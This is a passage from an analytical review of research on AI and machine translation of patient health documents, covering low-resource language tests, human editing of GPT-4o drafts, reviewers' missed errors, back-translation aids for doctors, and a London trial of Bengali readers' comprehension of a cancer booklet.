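Better scoring software could catch more of these errors. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh showed in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) that BLEURT, a common scoring tool, gave 0.67 out of 1 to a sentence that contradicted the original. They retrained a small version of it, mostly on pairs of sentences that either agreed or contradicted each other, and its scores then changed sharply when a "not" was added. Their version works only in English, but it could still score back-translations into English. A regulator that wanted automated scores could ask for separate checks on negations, numbers and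 drug names, which would be more useful than one score for overall similarity.

### Memorised leaflets and shared mistakes

The leaflets and their professional translations are public, so the models' training data may have included both. A model that had memorised the official Spanish text could score well without being able to translate a new leaflet. To test for this, Anyaegbuna and colleagues shuffled the sentences in ten documents and repeated the procedure, expecting scores to fall if the models had memorised the documents. The score did not change significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and language. Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6% and Gemini's rose by 3%.

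This is only mildly reassuring, because shuffling would disrupt a model that had memorised a leaflet from start to finish but not one that had memorised individual sentences. The team advises caution about Claude's Tagalog scores. A test on text that has never been public, such as a hospital's own discharge instructions, would be more convincing.

Those instructions are probably also harder to translate. Nigatu and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 1,000 sentences into Tigrinya and Amharic, another Ethiopian language. Half the sentences came from World Health Organization (WHO) articles and half from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. Native speakers and a doctor judged 38.5% of the translations from the articles and 46.6% of those from the summaries inadequate. The researchers had deliberately included sentences that did badly in back-translation, so neither rate is typical.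 But the difference suggests that a good result on leaflets may not carry over to the text that most often goes untranslated.

Agreement between models has a similar weakness. Anyaegbuna and colleagues argue that a model with systematic errors would stand out from the others, because four companies trained the models separately on different data. This reasoning holds if the models' errors are unrelated. Suppose two models each mistranslate 5% of sentences. If their errors are independent, both mistranslate only 0.25% of sentences, so comparing them exposes nearly every mistake. But if they learned their mistakes from the same web pages, they could get the same 5% wrong in the same way, and a comparison would miss those errors.

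It isn't known which is closer to the truth. The team describes Common Crawl as a main source of training text for language models in general, and suggests elsewhere that the four models may perform alike because of shared training approaches. Shared mistakes seem most likely in languages with little text, since every developer has to use much the same few pages. Finding out would require people who read the languages to mark the errors, which nobody did in this study. The team recommends that in future, bilingual clinicians check a random sample of translations.

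### The team's position on human review

Anyaegbuna and colleagues are more cautious about policy than their main finding might suggest. They say that the federal human-review requirement, though meant to ensure quality, may limit access for speakers of low-resource languages whose translators are scarce or unavailable. They think it worth investigating whether performance-based criteria would strike a better balance, with studies of what patients understand and tests on more kinds of document before any change. They also state that their own data "cannot support relaxing human review requirements for machine translation of critical medical documents". (The same group had set out a proposal for a performance-based standard in a policy paper the month before, which a later section describes.)

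For standard materials, they do claim support for HHS's emergency exception, which lets the translator check the translation afterwards. But people seldom need a vaccine leaflet in an emergency, let alone one that already has a professional translation.

The team also has a practical reason to want evidence soon. In a survey that the American Medical Association published in February 2025, 57% of US doctors were already using AI translation or planned to adopt it within a year, and many of them will decide whether to use it for each language with very little evidence to guide them.

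### Other tests in low-resource languages

Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025) dealt with the memorisation problem more directly in *OpenWHO*. They collected health courses that WHO had kept behind a login, and their professional translations, and found none of the course text in the public web collections they searched. They then tested translation systems on a hand hygiene course in nine low- to medium-resource languages, including Somali, Armenian and Albanian.

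Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best system, averaged 55.3 out of 100 on ChrF, which counts the sequences of letters that a translation shares with a professional one. NLLB, a dedicated translation system, averaged 50.5 (without Tetun, which it doesn't support). All the systems scored 7 to 12 points higher in French, Russian and Spanish.

That gap contradicts the impression that low-resource languages have caught up. However, the models were older than those of Anyaegbuna and colleagues, and ChrF scores in different languages are not strictly comparable because they depend on how each language builds its words. Rankings can also change depending on the score used. For Gemini, Somali came fourth of the nine on ChrF, but last of the eight languages covered when a language model looked for errors instead. Merx and colleagues used no human raters, so there is no way to tell which ranking is right.

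Two of the test's findings would matter to a regulator. Gemini made fewer mistranslations than NLLB but left out more information. Gemini also scored 3.6 points higher when it received the whole document than when it translated one sentence at a time. Sentence by sentence, it scored about the same as NLLB. Approval would therefore have to cover how a hospital uses a model as well as the model itself.

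In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues at Meta describe a family of translation systems for more than 1,600 languages. They found that existing models can often understand a language with little text but can't write it reliably. When they had models translate Bible passages from English into 1,560 languages, the output was often almost nothing like the real translation. Their own systems did much better. They had at least some useful ability to translate from 1,600 languages, but into only about 1,200.

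Hospitals mostly need translation out of English, which is the harder direction. The imbalance also raises another doubt about back-translation. A model that is better at translating from Haitian Creole than into it may produce a clumsy Creole sentence, then recover the intended meaning when translating it back into clear English. A patient who has only the clumsy sentence may not be able to work out that meaning. This is only a possibility, because Alastruey and colleagues did not test patient documents, and Haitian Creole has far more text than most of the languages they studied.

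In *Labadain-MedQA*, the Tetun study, two health professionals who speak Tetun as their first language rated translations without knowing which came from a person. They scored the human translations somewhat higher than a language model's, and the gap was too large to be chance. The researchers gave the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, help that a busy clinic wouldn't provide, including ten sample translations, a second pass to correct the spelling, and instructions they had improved after inspecting its early output.

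The Tetun study also shows how automated scores can mislead. When the researchers removed accents and apostrophes and replaced hyphens with spaces, the BLEU score rose from 23.5 to 26.7, although the meaning of the translations had not changed. Many low-resource languages have unsettled spelling, so a system could pass or fail a minimum BLEU requirement because of how it uses accents, apostrophes or hyphens.

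### Languages still without a test

Five of the eight languages that Anyaegbuna and colleagues chose cover about 77% of people with LEP. Even if everyone who speaks one of the other three (Korean, Russian or Haitian Creole) at home had LEP, at least three million people with LEP would speak a language outside the eight. The team also tested Chinese only in simplified characters, though many Chinese Americans read traditional ones, and did not distinguish standard written Arabic from the dialects that most Arabic-speaking patients use.

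Evidence for languages outside the eight is limited and uneven. Human raters have judged language models on patient instructions in Portuguese and, in a very small test, Albanian. The evidence for Armenian consists of Google Translate results from 2021 and the automated scores from the hand-hygiene course, while Farsi has only the same Google Translate results. In Amharic and Tigrinya, Nigatu and colleagues closely examined only Google Translate. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Low-Resource Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), a doctoral thesis, includes Tigrinya and Dari, but it covers conversations between patients and clinicians, not documents. For Somali, the poor results at Seattle Children's came from a dedicated translation system, and a later section describes a test of GPT-4o.

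None of these tests of health documents includes Hmong, Khmu, Cape Verdean Creole or any Mayan language, although US hospitals treat patients who speak them. Automated scoring is unlikely to cover them soon, because none is on Unbabel's list for COMET. Where scoring software hasn't been trained on a language, someone who reads that language has to judge the translation.

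## A comparison of human-edited and unedited AI translation

Professional translators can correct an AI draft in less than half the time they need to translate from scratch, and the result is about as good, according to one of the first studies of this method in healthcare. The study, *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025), compared three versions of the same texts: GPT-4o's translation, the same translation after a professional had edited it, and a professional's own translation. Editing fixed some poor drafts. But the study doesn't show how many dangerous errors the editors missed, and experiments outside healthcare suggest that reviewers miss many.

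### Texts, translators and raters

The team chose 20 discharge instructions that doctors at Boston Children's Hospital had written for individual patients in 2023. The Seattle study had little text of this kind. The instructions averaged only 75 words but were hard to read, at a 10th- to 12th-grade level.

On 1 December 2024 the team gave each text to GPT-4o once per language, with a simple prompt, to imitate what a clinician would do. One translation company supplied both the editors and the professional translators, who worked separately.

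The 42 raters were 12 translators from a second company, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers, with six to eight raters for each language. They saw the English text but weren't told how each translation was produced. They used the same kind of five-point scales as the Seattle raters, plus one for overall quality. Only the translators scored adequacy and fluency. The caregivers were bilingual, so their ratings don't show what a parent who reads no English would understand.

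### Results by language

| | GPT-4o alone, compared with professionals | Edited GPT-4o, compared with professionals | Minutes to edit | Minutes to translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Similar | Better | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Bengali | Similar | Better | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Simplified Chinese | Worse | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Arabic | Worse | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Somali | Much worse | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 |
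| Armenian | Much worse | Better | 11.2 | 13.0 |

*The edited versions' results are for overall quality. "Similar" means no statistically significant difference.*

The Armenian results are the best evidence that a reviewer can repair a bad draft. Unedited GPT-4o translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional translations and 3.9 for the edited versions. In Somali, editing raised the scores for meaning, risk of harm and overall quality to the level of professional translations, but scores for adequacy and fluency stayed lower.

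GPT-4o's Bengali translations averaged 3.6 and the professionals' averaged 3.5, which was surprising because Bengali usually counts as a low-resource language. A regulator who used the amount of digital text to decide which languages needed review would have misjudged Bengali. Brewster and colleagues suggest that unedited translation may be acceptable for some low-risk, non-clinical tasks, such as scheduling appointments, but only in languages that meet rigorous performance standards.

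Raters also picked their favourite version of each text. Across all raters and languages, 46.5% of choices appear to have gone to the edited version and 28.4% to the professional one. The abstract doesn't label these figures, but its wording and the results by language support this reading. The remaining quarter presumably went to unedited GPT-4o or to no preference. Somali was the exception, with 42.5% for the professional version and 38.3% for the edited one. In Bengali, 53.6% of choices went to the edited version and only 22.1% to the unedited one, so editing evidently made improvements that didn't show up in the similar average scores.

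Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the team ran as many as 60 comparisons, on five scales in six languages, without adjusting for multiple comparisons. The team also set no noninferiority margin, so a finding of "similar" doesn't rule out a meaningful gap. The main article reports average scores for the risk of harm but not how many sheets had a critical error, which a safety regulator would most want to know.

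Edited translations did better than professional ones in the three languages in which the editors took longest and the professionals were fastest, although editing took only a tenth of a minute longer for Bengali than for Chinese. Perhaps the editors were more careful in these languages, or perhaps the professionals were hastier and their translations were easier to beat. With only six languages, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

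Older evidence is less favourable to editing. In *Machine Translation of Public Health Materials From English to Chinese*, a feasibility study with earlier software, a public health professional edited machine translations of four documents. Three of five raters, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the original human translation every time.

### Hours of work and hours of cover

Across the six languages, editing AI translations took 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 minutes for translating from scratch. A hospital with 1,000 such texts a month would need about 118 hours for editing or 280 hours for translation. If a full-time translator has 140 hours a month for this work, the hospital would need one translator to edit the texts or two to translate them from scratch.

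The averages give all six languages equal weight, so the actual saving depends on which languages are needed. Editing 1,000 Spanish texts would take 150 hours, compared with 275 for translating them. For Armenian, the figures would be 187 and 217 hours, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving also depends on the length of the texts. The median sheet in the Seattle study had 243 words, which at the same pace per word would take 23 minutes to edit and 55 to translate. Editing 1,000 sheets of that length would take about 385 hours.

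Better AI drafts don't reliably take less time to edit. GPT-4o translated far better into Spanish than into Somali, yet the Spanish drafts took more than twice as long to edit. In a study of more than 30 professional translators working from English into Czech, better translation software led to fewer changes, but its effect on editing time was not straightforward (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021, *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*).

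*Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Implementation Impacts in Social and Health Care* reports that in-house translators at a public health and social care organisation in Finland accepted only 11% of AI-translated Swedish segments and 16% of English ones without edits. The edited segments weren't necessarily wrong, since a translator may prefer another wording. A hospital that wants the full saving from AI translation would have to tell its editors which changes are worth making.

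Editing a draft instead of translating from scratch may barely shorten a patient's wait, even if it saves a lot of work. The times from Boston exclude administration and time in the translation company's queue. Martos and colleagues put the whole process at 90 minutes or more. If translation takes 17 of those 90 minutes, editing a draft would reduce the total to about 80.

The harder problem is having a translator for the right language available. Suppose a hospital discharges 20 Armenian-speaking patients a month. Editing their discharge sheets would take less than four hours in total, but patients leave at all hours, so checking each sheet promptly would require an Armenian translator to be reachable around the clock, or about 730 hours a month. Faster editing would not reduce the time a translator must be reachable.

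Hospitals can share this coverage through a remote service. Fifty such hospitals would together need about 187 hours of Armenian editing a month, which would keep one translator busy, but one translator couldn't cover every night and weekend. Sharing helps much less for languages with few qualified translators anywhere. Contra Costa's outside phone service couldn't find interpreters for some patients' languages, and a written translation service may have the same problem.

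### How many errors reviewers miss

In one experiment, unaided professional translators corrected fewer than half of the serious errors planted by researchers. For *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) put 13 errors into machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. Twenty-four professionals then edited the translations, half in Italian and half in Dutch. Six saw plain text, and the other 18 saw highlights on words that might be wrong.

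The six reviewers without highlights corrected 44% of the errors. Three of them restored a missing negation, but only one corrected two swapped numbers. Three of the wrong acronyms were missed by all six, so they were probably hard to spot, and a second reviewer might not have helped.

Highlights raised the share of errors corrected to between 60% and 63%. In one version, the software marked all 13 errors in both languages, but the translators still left 40% of them uncorrected. It also marked a lot of text that needed no change, and some translators complained that the highlights were distracting or too inaccurate to rely on. Most thought the highlights hadn't helped them find errors, although the results suggest otherwise.

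These figures may not apply to discharge instructions. The planted errors included a title translated too literally, which is unlikely to harm a patient, and the translators had no glossary or spellchecker. A hospital translator who knows that a child will take the medicine that night may also read more carefully.

An editor's knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, studied French machine translations of abstracts about language technology. Four translators and linguists left 131 of 358 errors (37%) untouched. Sixteen experts in the field, whom the researchers had encouraged to edit their own abstracts, left 68 of 353 (19%). The translators and linguists introduced 26 new errors, and the experts introduced 33. The experts were better with terminology, while the translators kept closer to the meaning of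 the original.

A bilingual doctor might therefore catch a wrong medical term that a translator accepts, but miss a shift in meaning that a translator would notice. Nobody seems to have tested this by counting the errors that bilingual clinicians miss in translated instructions. Such a test would be useful because hospitals with no translator for a language may still have a nurse or doctor who speaks it.

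The most encouraging result comes from checking notes produced by speech-recognition software, not translations. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Checking these notes is probably easier than checking a translation, since the reviewer works in one language and a misheard word often looks out of place. Omissions are hard to spot, according to the paper, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A translator can find them by comparing the translation with the English line by line, which the federal rule doesn't clearly require.

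These results change the model in the first section, which assumed that review lowers the share of translations with a critical error from 5% to 1%. If reviewers correct only 44% of critical errors, and each faulty sheet contains one such error, the share falls only to 2.8%. With the model's other invented numbers unchanged, requiring review does less harm than dropping it only if more than 87% of patients receive a reviewed translation, up from 79%. Imperfect review still helps the patients who get it, but that benefit offsets less of the harm to patients who get only English.

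### Trust and time pressure

Reviewers may check less carefully when they trust the software. Briva-Iglesias warns that people may rely too much on fluent output and argues that reviewers must actually be able to catch serious mistakes. The concern is plausible, but the best evidence for it comes from research on images, not translation.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

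A translator who has approved a hundred good Spanish drafts may be like those radiologists after the first ten images. If so, better software could make translators more likely to miss each remaining error, even as the total number of errors falls. The effect may be smaller in translation, because a translator can compare two texts word by word, whereas reading a mammogram is often a matter of judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it found did not directly test whether fluent AI text makes people less critical.

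There is even less evidence on time pressure. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* states in its discussion that reviewers do worse under the pressure of real work, but this is not a result of the study. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and the improvement in the text, but their fast translators worked quickly by habit rather than because they were rushed. None of these experiments tested translators under the time pressure of patient care, such as when a family is waiting to go home and several more sheets need translating.

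A hospital could test its reviewers by planting a few known errors in draft translations and removing any they miss before the sheets go out. This would show roughly what share of errors reviewers catch in each language and on busy and quiet nights. It would also add a performance standard for reviewers to the human-review requirement.

### Aids for doctors who can't read the translation

When no reviewer is available, software can give a doctor some idea of whether a translation is safe. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested two such aids on 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors read 28 sentences from real emergency discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions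 aloud.

All the doctors first decided without help. Then 30 of them saw a quality estimate, which is a software-generated assessment of how well a translation keeps the meaning of the original. The other 35 saw a back-translation into English.

The quality estimates improved the doctors' overall score, which combined the correctness of their decisions with their confidence, but the back-translations did not. However, the back-translations were much better at exposing dangerous errors. For a mistranslated sentence about two antibiotics, 94% of the doctors who saw the back-translation correctly withheld the Chinese translation, compared with 53% of those who saw the quality estimate. For a mistranslated sentence about draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

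The software's estimates were part of the problem. Bilingual doctors had judged that nine of the 28 translations carried at least a moderate risk of harm, but the software gave two of those nine its best label and only two its worst. Even so, the doctors who used the estimates were more confident in them than the other doctors were in back-translation. The team had picked some sentences for their difficulty, so nine in 28 is not a typical error rate.

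### How AskQE works

AskQE (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) turns back-translation into a set of questions, so the doctor doesn't have to compare two whole texts. In an invented example, "Take one tablet twice a day for seven days" is mistranslated as seventeen days.

1. A language model lists the separate facts in the English sentence: one tablet, twice a day, seven days. A second program discards any fact that contradicts the sentence.
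2. A language model writes questions about the sentence and these facts, such as "How long should the patient take the tablets?"
3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
4. The model that wrote the questions answers each one twice, once from the original sentence and once from the back-translation. Here it answers "for seven days" and "for seventeen days".
5. The program compares each pair of answers and averages the results into a score for the translation.

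One way to compare answers is to measure how many words they share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two answers in the example share two of their three words, so they score 0.67. If the answers to the other two questions match perfectly, the average is (1 + 1 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.89. This score is high even though the translation more than doubles the length of treatment. The answers are more useful than the score because a doctor who saw them side by side would notice the problem at once.

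The method was first tested on COVID-19 texts in Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese with artificial errors. Translations with a spelling mistake averaged 0.815, and those with an altered meaning averaged 0.496. Real errors in biomedical translations, in five mostly European languages, were much harder to separate by severity. Translations averaged 0.736 when their worst error was trivial and 0.688 when it was critical.

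Ki and colleagues then simulated a person who accepts or rejects each biomedical translation according to its score. AskQE's decisions agreed with those based on professional translators' error markings 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for the best rival measure. That is only slightly better than the 74.19% agreement from a rule that rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed. This rule must have accepted almost every translation, because AskQE generated an average of 3.4 questions per text. A strict rule, with a limit of one differing answer, agreed only 42.16% of the time, probably because harmless rewording often changes an answer.

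AskQE relies on back-translation, so it can miss errors that the second translation hides. The researchers consider this unlikely with good software, but that seems optimistic for a language like Tigrinya.

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) later gave the questions and answers to real people. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to judge 20 translated sentences about COVID-19, half of which were good enough to share. Each person decided first without help and then with one of four aids.

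| Aid | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Table of AskQE questions and answers | 76.5% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% |
| Highlights on possible errors | 64.7% |

*Guessing would give 50%.*

The difference between AskQE and plain back-translation could be due to chance. People recognised good translations more easily than bad ones, although recognising bad ones matters more for safety. The language model's explanations led people to abandon a correct decision most often, in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% for the AskQE tables.

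People who used the best of these aids still misjudged nearly one sentence in four, and a discharge sheet has many sentences. None of the aids satisfies the federal rule, because the person judging the translation can't read it. They could still help a doctor at night spot a suspicious sentence, then reword the English and try again or ask a phone interpreter about it. Both experiments with real users were in Chinese and Spanish, for which translators are easiest to find. For Khmu or a Mayan language, the doctor would first need software that could reliably translate the language back into English.

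## The London trial of what Bengali-speaking readers understood

Nearly all the studies so far asked experts whether a translation was right. Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, instead tested what readers understood. They gave Bengali speakers in London a booklet on cancer treatment, translated by either Google Translate or professionals. The machine version had 11 errors that changed the meaning and the professional version had one, yet about the same small share of each group understood what the treatment was for. The trial can't show that the errors didn't matter, mainly because so few people understood either version.

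### The booklet and its readers

The team recruited adults in East and North London through community leaders, social media and visits to community groups, and offered a £20 voucher for each of two sessions. Participants had to prefer medical information in Bengali or Sylheti and be able to read Bengali. Sylheti, which most British Bangladeshis speak, is rarely written, so many of its speakers read Bengali instead. In April and May 2025, 123 people joined, and 121 of them answered at least some of the questions.

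The participants were healthy, and the team asked them to imagine helping a friend or relative newly diagnosed with myeloma, a blood cancer that treatment can control but not cure. Four in five did not know what myeloma was, and a third had no more than primary education. About a fifth rated their own English as good or better, so not all of them had LEP in the American sense.

The charity Myeloma UK wrote the booklet to a European "easy-to-read" standard meant mainly for people with learning disabilities, and few patient leaflets are simpler. Hibbs and colleagues chose Google Translate partly because many British health organisations and charities use Recite Me, a website tool that relies on it. They also thought dedicated translation systems were still better than language models in Bengali. The Boston experiment on edited translations suggests otherwise, since raters scored GPT-4o's Bengali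 about as highly as the professionals'. The London trial therefore tested a tool that British patients encounter, but a newer model might have made fewer errors.

A translator produced the professional version, a second translator checked it against the English, and a proofreader read only the Bengali. An assessor who didn't know which version was which then marked both by the criteria of the Chartered Institute of Linguists. The professional version passed with 73 out of 100 and the machine version failed with 51. Besides the errors that changed the meaning, the assessor found 4 lesser inaccuracies in the professional version and 19 in the machine version.

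### What the readers understood

Participants had 15 minutes to read the booklet. They then put it away and an interpreter read the questions aloud, so the test partly measured memory. Readers were counted as understanding the aim of treatment if they correctly answered both of two questions. The first was a multiple-choice question about the main goal of treatment. The correct answer, out of four, was to make the myeloma go away for a while so that people live longer and feel better. The other was a true-or-false question about whether the medicines can cure the disease completely.

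| Correct answers | Machine translation (61 readers) | Professional translation (60 readers) | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal of treatment | 15 (25%) | 14 (23%) | 25% |
| Whether the medicines can cure | 24 (39%) | 29 (48%) | 50% |
| Both | 10 (16%) | 9 (15%) | 12.5% |

The last column is a calculation from the number of options, and it is rather damning. Both groups did about as well as people who had never opened the booklet and ticked boxes at random. They probably weren't guessing, though. More than half failed to reject the statement that the medicines can cure myeloma, so many may have come away believing in a cure. (Some may simply have skipped the question, which also counted as wrong.)

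Hibbs and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.99 after adjusting for age, education and similar differences. An odds ratio compares the odds of understanding in the two groups, and 1 means the odds are equal. But the 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 2.99, so the machine version could plausibly have cut the odds to a third or tripled them.

Of the 121 readers, 19 (15.7%) understood the aim. The machine group did 1.4 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from about 12 points worse to 14 points better. On the question about a cure, the machine group did 9 points worse, and the true gap could be as large as 27 points.

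This exploratory trial set no noninferiority margin. Google Translate could plausibly be 12 points worse than the professional version, so it would have passed with a margin of 15 points but not with a margin of 10. Only 15% of the people who read the professional version understood the aim, though, so a booklet whose aim nobody understood would also have been within the 15-point margin.

(The published odds ratio before adjustment, 1.15, doesn't quite fit these counts, which give 1.11. It does fit 9 correct readers out of 62, so the team probably counted the two people who handed in no answers as wrong. The conclusion is the same either way.)

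A larger trial would narrow the interval but would not solve the other problem. If hardly anyone understands a text even when it is accurate, errors can lower comprehension only slightly. Suppose translation errors mislead one in three of the readers who would otherwise have understood the text. If 90% understand the accurate version, 60% will understand the faulty one, and a trial with 60 readers per group would easily detect the difference. If 15% understand the accurate version, 10% will understand the faulty one, and a trial of that size would almost certainly miss the difference.

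The trial also had no comparison group that read the booklet in English or read no booklet, so it could not show whether either translation taught its readers anything about the aim of treatment.

### Where the errors fell

At least one of the machine's errors concerned the point that the main questions tested. The machine translated "The medicine will help you to: Kill as many myeloma cells as possible" as an instruction to the patient to kill as many myeloma cells as possible. That is a bad error, but it doesn't imply that the medicine is or isn't a cure, so a puzzled reader could still answer both questions correctly.

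The professional version had a subtler flaw on the same subject. It turned "help you live longer" into "help you live long", which means a long life rather than a longer one than the patient would otherwise have. A reader who took that literally might well choose one of the answers about a cure. The better translation may therefore have lost some marks on the point being tested, though the results don't show whether it did.

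Several of the machine's other errors were in passages that no question covered. The assessor found its version of "You might get more infections" incomprehensible. "Side effects" became "harmful side", and a sentence about the doctor and nurse who look after the patient read as if the nurse were receiving care. The remaining questions asked what remission means and whom to ask about when to take the medicines. A reader could therefore have missed the warning about infections and still got full marks, although infection is arguably the most urgent subject in the booklet because a fever during this treatment is an emergency.

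Readers apparently noticed few problems. The two groups gave similar ratings for how clear the language was and how confident they felt explaining the booklet to a relative. This bears on the idea behind California's disclosure law that a warned patient can judge how far to trust an AI-written text.

### The consent consultation

One to two weeks later, 92 of the participants came back for a mock hospital appointment, and 91 completed it. In groups of 4 to 12, they listened to a blood-cancer doctor and a professional interpreter explain a four-drug treatment for myeloma, following the standard British consent form. Some participants had the form in English only, and the rest had a bilingual form with a professional Bengali translation between the lines of English.

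Of the 45 people given the bilingual form, 27 (60%) understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 16 of the 46 (35%) given the English form. The difference was 25 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 5 to 45. People given the bilingual form were also more confident that they had understood, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Their median score across all six questions was 4, compared with 3 in the English-form group, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

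Hibbs and colleagues suggest two reasons why the form helped. Participants could read along in Bengali while they listened, and the interpreter could read out the Bengali for technical terms instead of improvising it. The second reason implies that interpreters work better with a translation in front of them, which matters for hospitals that treat interpreters as a substitute for translated documents.

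The result is less certain than it looks, because everyone in a consultation heard the same doctor and interpreter. An especially clear doctor would have raised the whole group's scores, and the adjustments the team describes don't account for this. If answers within a consultation were even slightly alike (for example, a correlation of 0.1 with eight people in each), the interval would widen to about −1 to 51 points, which just includes no effect.

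Even so, this is one of the few direct comparisons between a written translation and the usual fallback of an English document with an interpreter. Nearly two thirds of the people given the English document missed the most important fact about the treatment, even with a doctor and a qualified interpreter in the room. That strengthens the case for giving patients translated text. It doesn't show that an unreviewed machine translation would have helped as much, because the Bengali form was a professional translation.

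A hospital can copy the idea without machine translation, since translators can prepare a standard form once and the doctor can adapt it to each patient by ticking boxes. Hibbs and colleagues recommend such forms as cheap and fairly simple, though the forms would not help with individually written discharge instructions.

### Accuracy and comprehension

A regulator going by the assessor's marks would have approved the professionally translated booklet and rejected the machine-translated one, but the questions about the aim of treatment would have given no reason to prefer either. Neither test would have helped patients much, because 85% of the people who read the professional translation didn't understand what the treatment was for.

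A translation can match the original accurately and still be misunderstood, because comprehension also depends on the reader's schooling, knowledge of the subject and state of mind. Medical vocabulary is a common obstacle. In *To Reconstruct or Not to Reconstruct*, an Australian pilot of a Vietnamese and Arabic guide to breast reconstruction, many of the women interviewed were happy with the translation's accuracy, but their understanding varied because some found the medical terms hard. In *The reception of translated vaccination information*, native Spanish speakers read a translated text piece by piece and said when it stopped making sense. Medical language gave them the most trouble.

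The opposite case, in which readers understand a wrong translation perfectly, is more dangerous. The Russian version of an instruction to hold a medicine was "continue the medicine". Anyone can follow that, and a patient asked whether the sheet was clear would say yes. Comprehension questions catch such an error only if they cover the passage it appears in and the examiner marks the answers against the English original. If a booklet makes 40 separate points and the questions cover three, a single error has about a one in 13 chance of falling on a tested point. An expert who compares the texts line by line can check all 40, so a comprehension test can't replace that comparison.

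Low comprehension also changes the trade-off between unreviewed translation and English. In the first section's model, a correct translation does no harm, which assumes the patient understands it. Suppose only a share *u* of readers understand the text. A correct instruction helps them and a wrong one harms them, while the other readers are no better off than with English. The advantage of an unreviewed translation over an English sheet is then *u*(*A* − *pB*) per patient.

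With the invented values used there (5% of unreviewed translations have a critical error, which does five times the harm of an English sheet), the advantage per 1,000 patients is 750 units if everyone understands and about 113 if 15% do. Review that cuts the error rate to 1% raises the 113 to about 143, while getting 60% of readers to understand, without review, raises it to 450. Whether translation beats English doesn't depend on *u*, but the size of the benefit does. The 15% and 60% figures come from one rather difficult fact about cancer treatment, and "take one tablet at night" is presumably easier to understand. Still, a hospital that spends its whole language budget on accuracy may do better to spend some of it on helping readers understand.

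### Other tests with readers

In a search that ended in September 2025, Elliott and colleagues found only one study with members of the public, the Google Translate test by Taira and colleagues. Its volunteers were bilingual, so they didn't depend on a translation. Two later studies tested the intended kind of reader, the London trial in Bengali and a small pilot with real patients in Spanish. There seem to be no such tests in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Somali or Haitian Creole.

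*Evaluating the Safety and Impact of Large Language Model Spanish Translations* (2026), a conference abstract, reports the Spanish pilot, which included 65 emergency patients. The first 22 received the usual discharge instructions. The next 43 also received a Spanish translation by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no confirmed failures when Carreras Tartak and colleagues tested it on 100 sheets. A Spanish-speaking doctor checked each translation within 24 hours and flagged one, in which the word for "driving" was ambiguous. With only 43 translations, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 12%.

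Within eight days of discharge, interviewers reached 13 patients from the first group and 30 from the second, and scored their understanding of seven subjects from 1 to 4. On six subjects, the median scores were already between 3.5 and 4 without the translation, which left it little room to help, the reverse of the problem in London. The exception was when to return to the emergency department, perhaps the most important subject, where the median rose from 1 to 2, which is still poor. The p-value for that rise was 0.009, but a simple correction for testing seven subjects raises it to 0.06. The two groups also came from different periods, and a third of the patients never gave an interview.

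Two other studies looked at comprehension outside hospitals. In *Translation facilitates comprehension of health-related crisis information*, O'Brien and Cadwell (2017) found that translation helped people in Kenya understand such information. In *Comprehension and Trust in Crises*, Rossetti, O'Brien and Cadwell (2020) asked 61 Italian speakers about translated flood warnings to learn whether knowing that a machine or an editor had been involved changed their comprehension and trust, but reached no firm conclusion.

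There is more evidence on simplifying text within one language. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, people answered 82% of questions correctly after reading reports simplified by ChatGPT, compared with 62% after reading the originals. The improvement for pathology reports was small and could have been due to chance. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, patients identified the main point of a scan report in 60% of cases with the original report and 74% with a ChatGPT summary. With the summary, 23% of answers moved closer to the radiologist's and 6% moved further away.

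Simplification can also lose information. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, found that trained patient actors understood simplified letters better than standard ones. But according to a commentary by Ayre, Shao and Dunn (2026), *Why We Need Patients and Community at the Center*, the simplified letters left out five of the points the researchers had meant to test. A language model can simplify and translate in one step, which might help readers like those in London more than a better translation would, but none of these tests combined simplification with translation.

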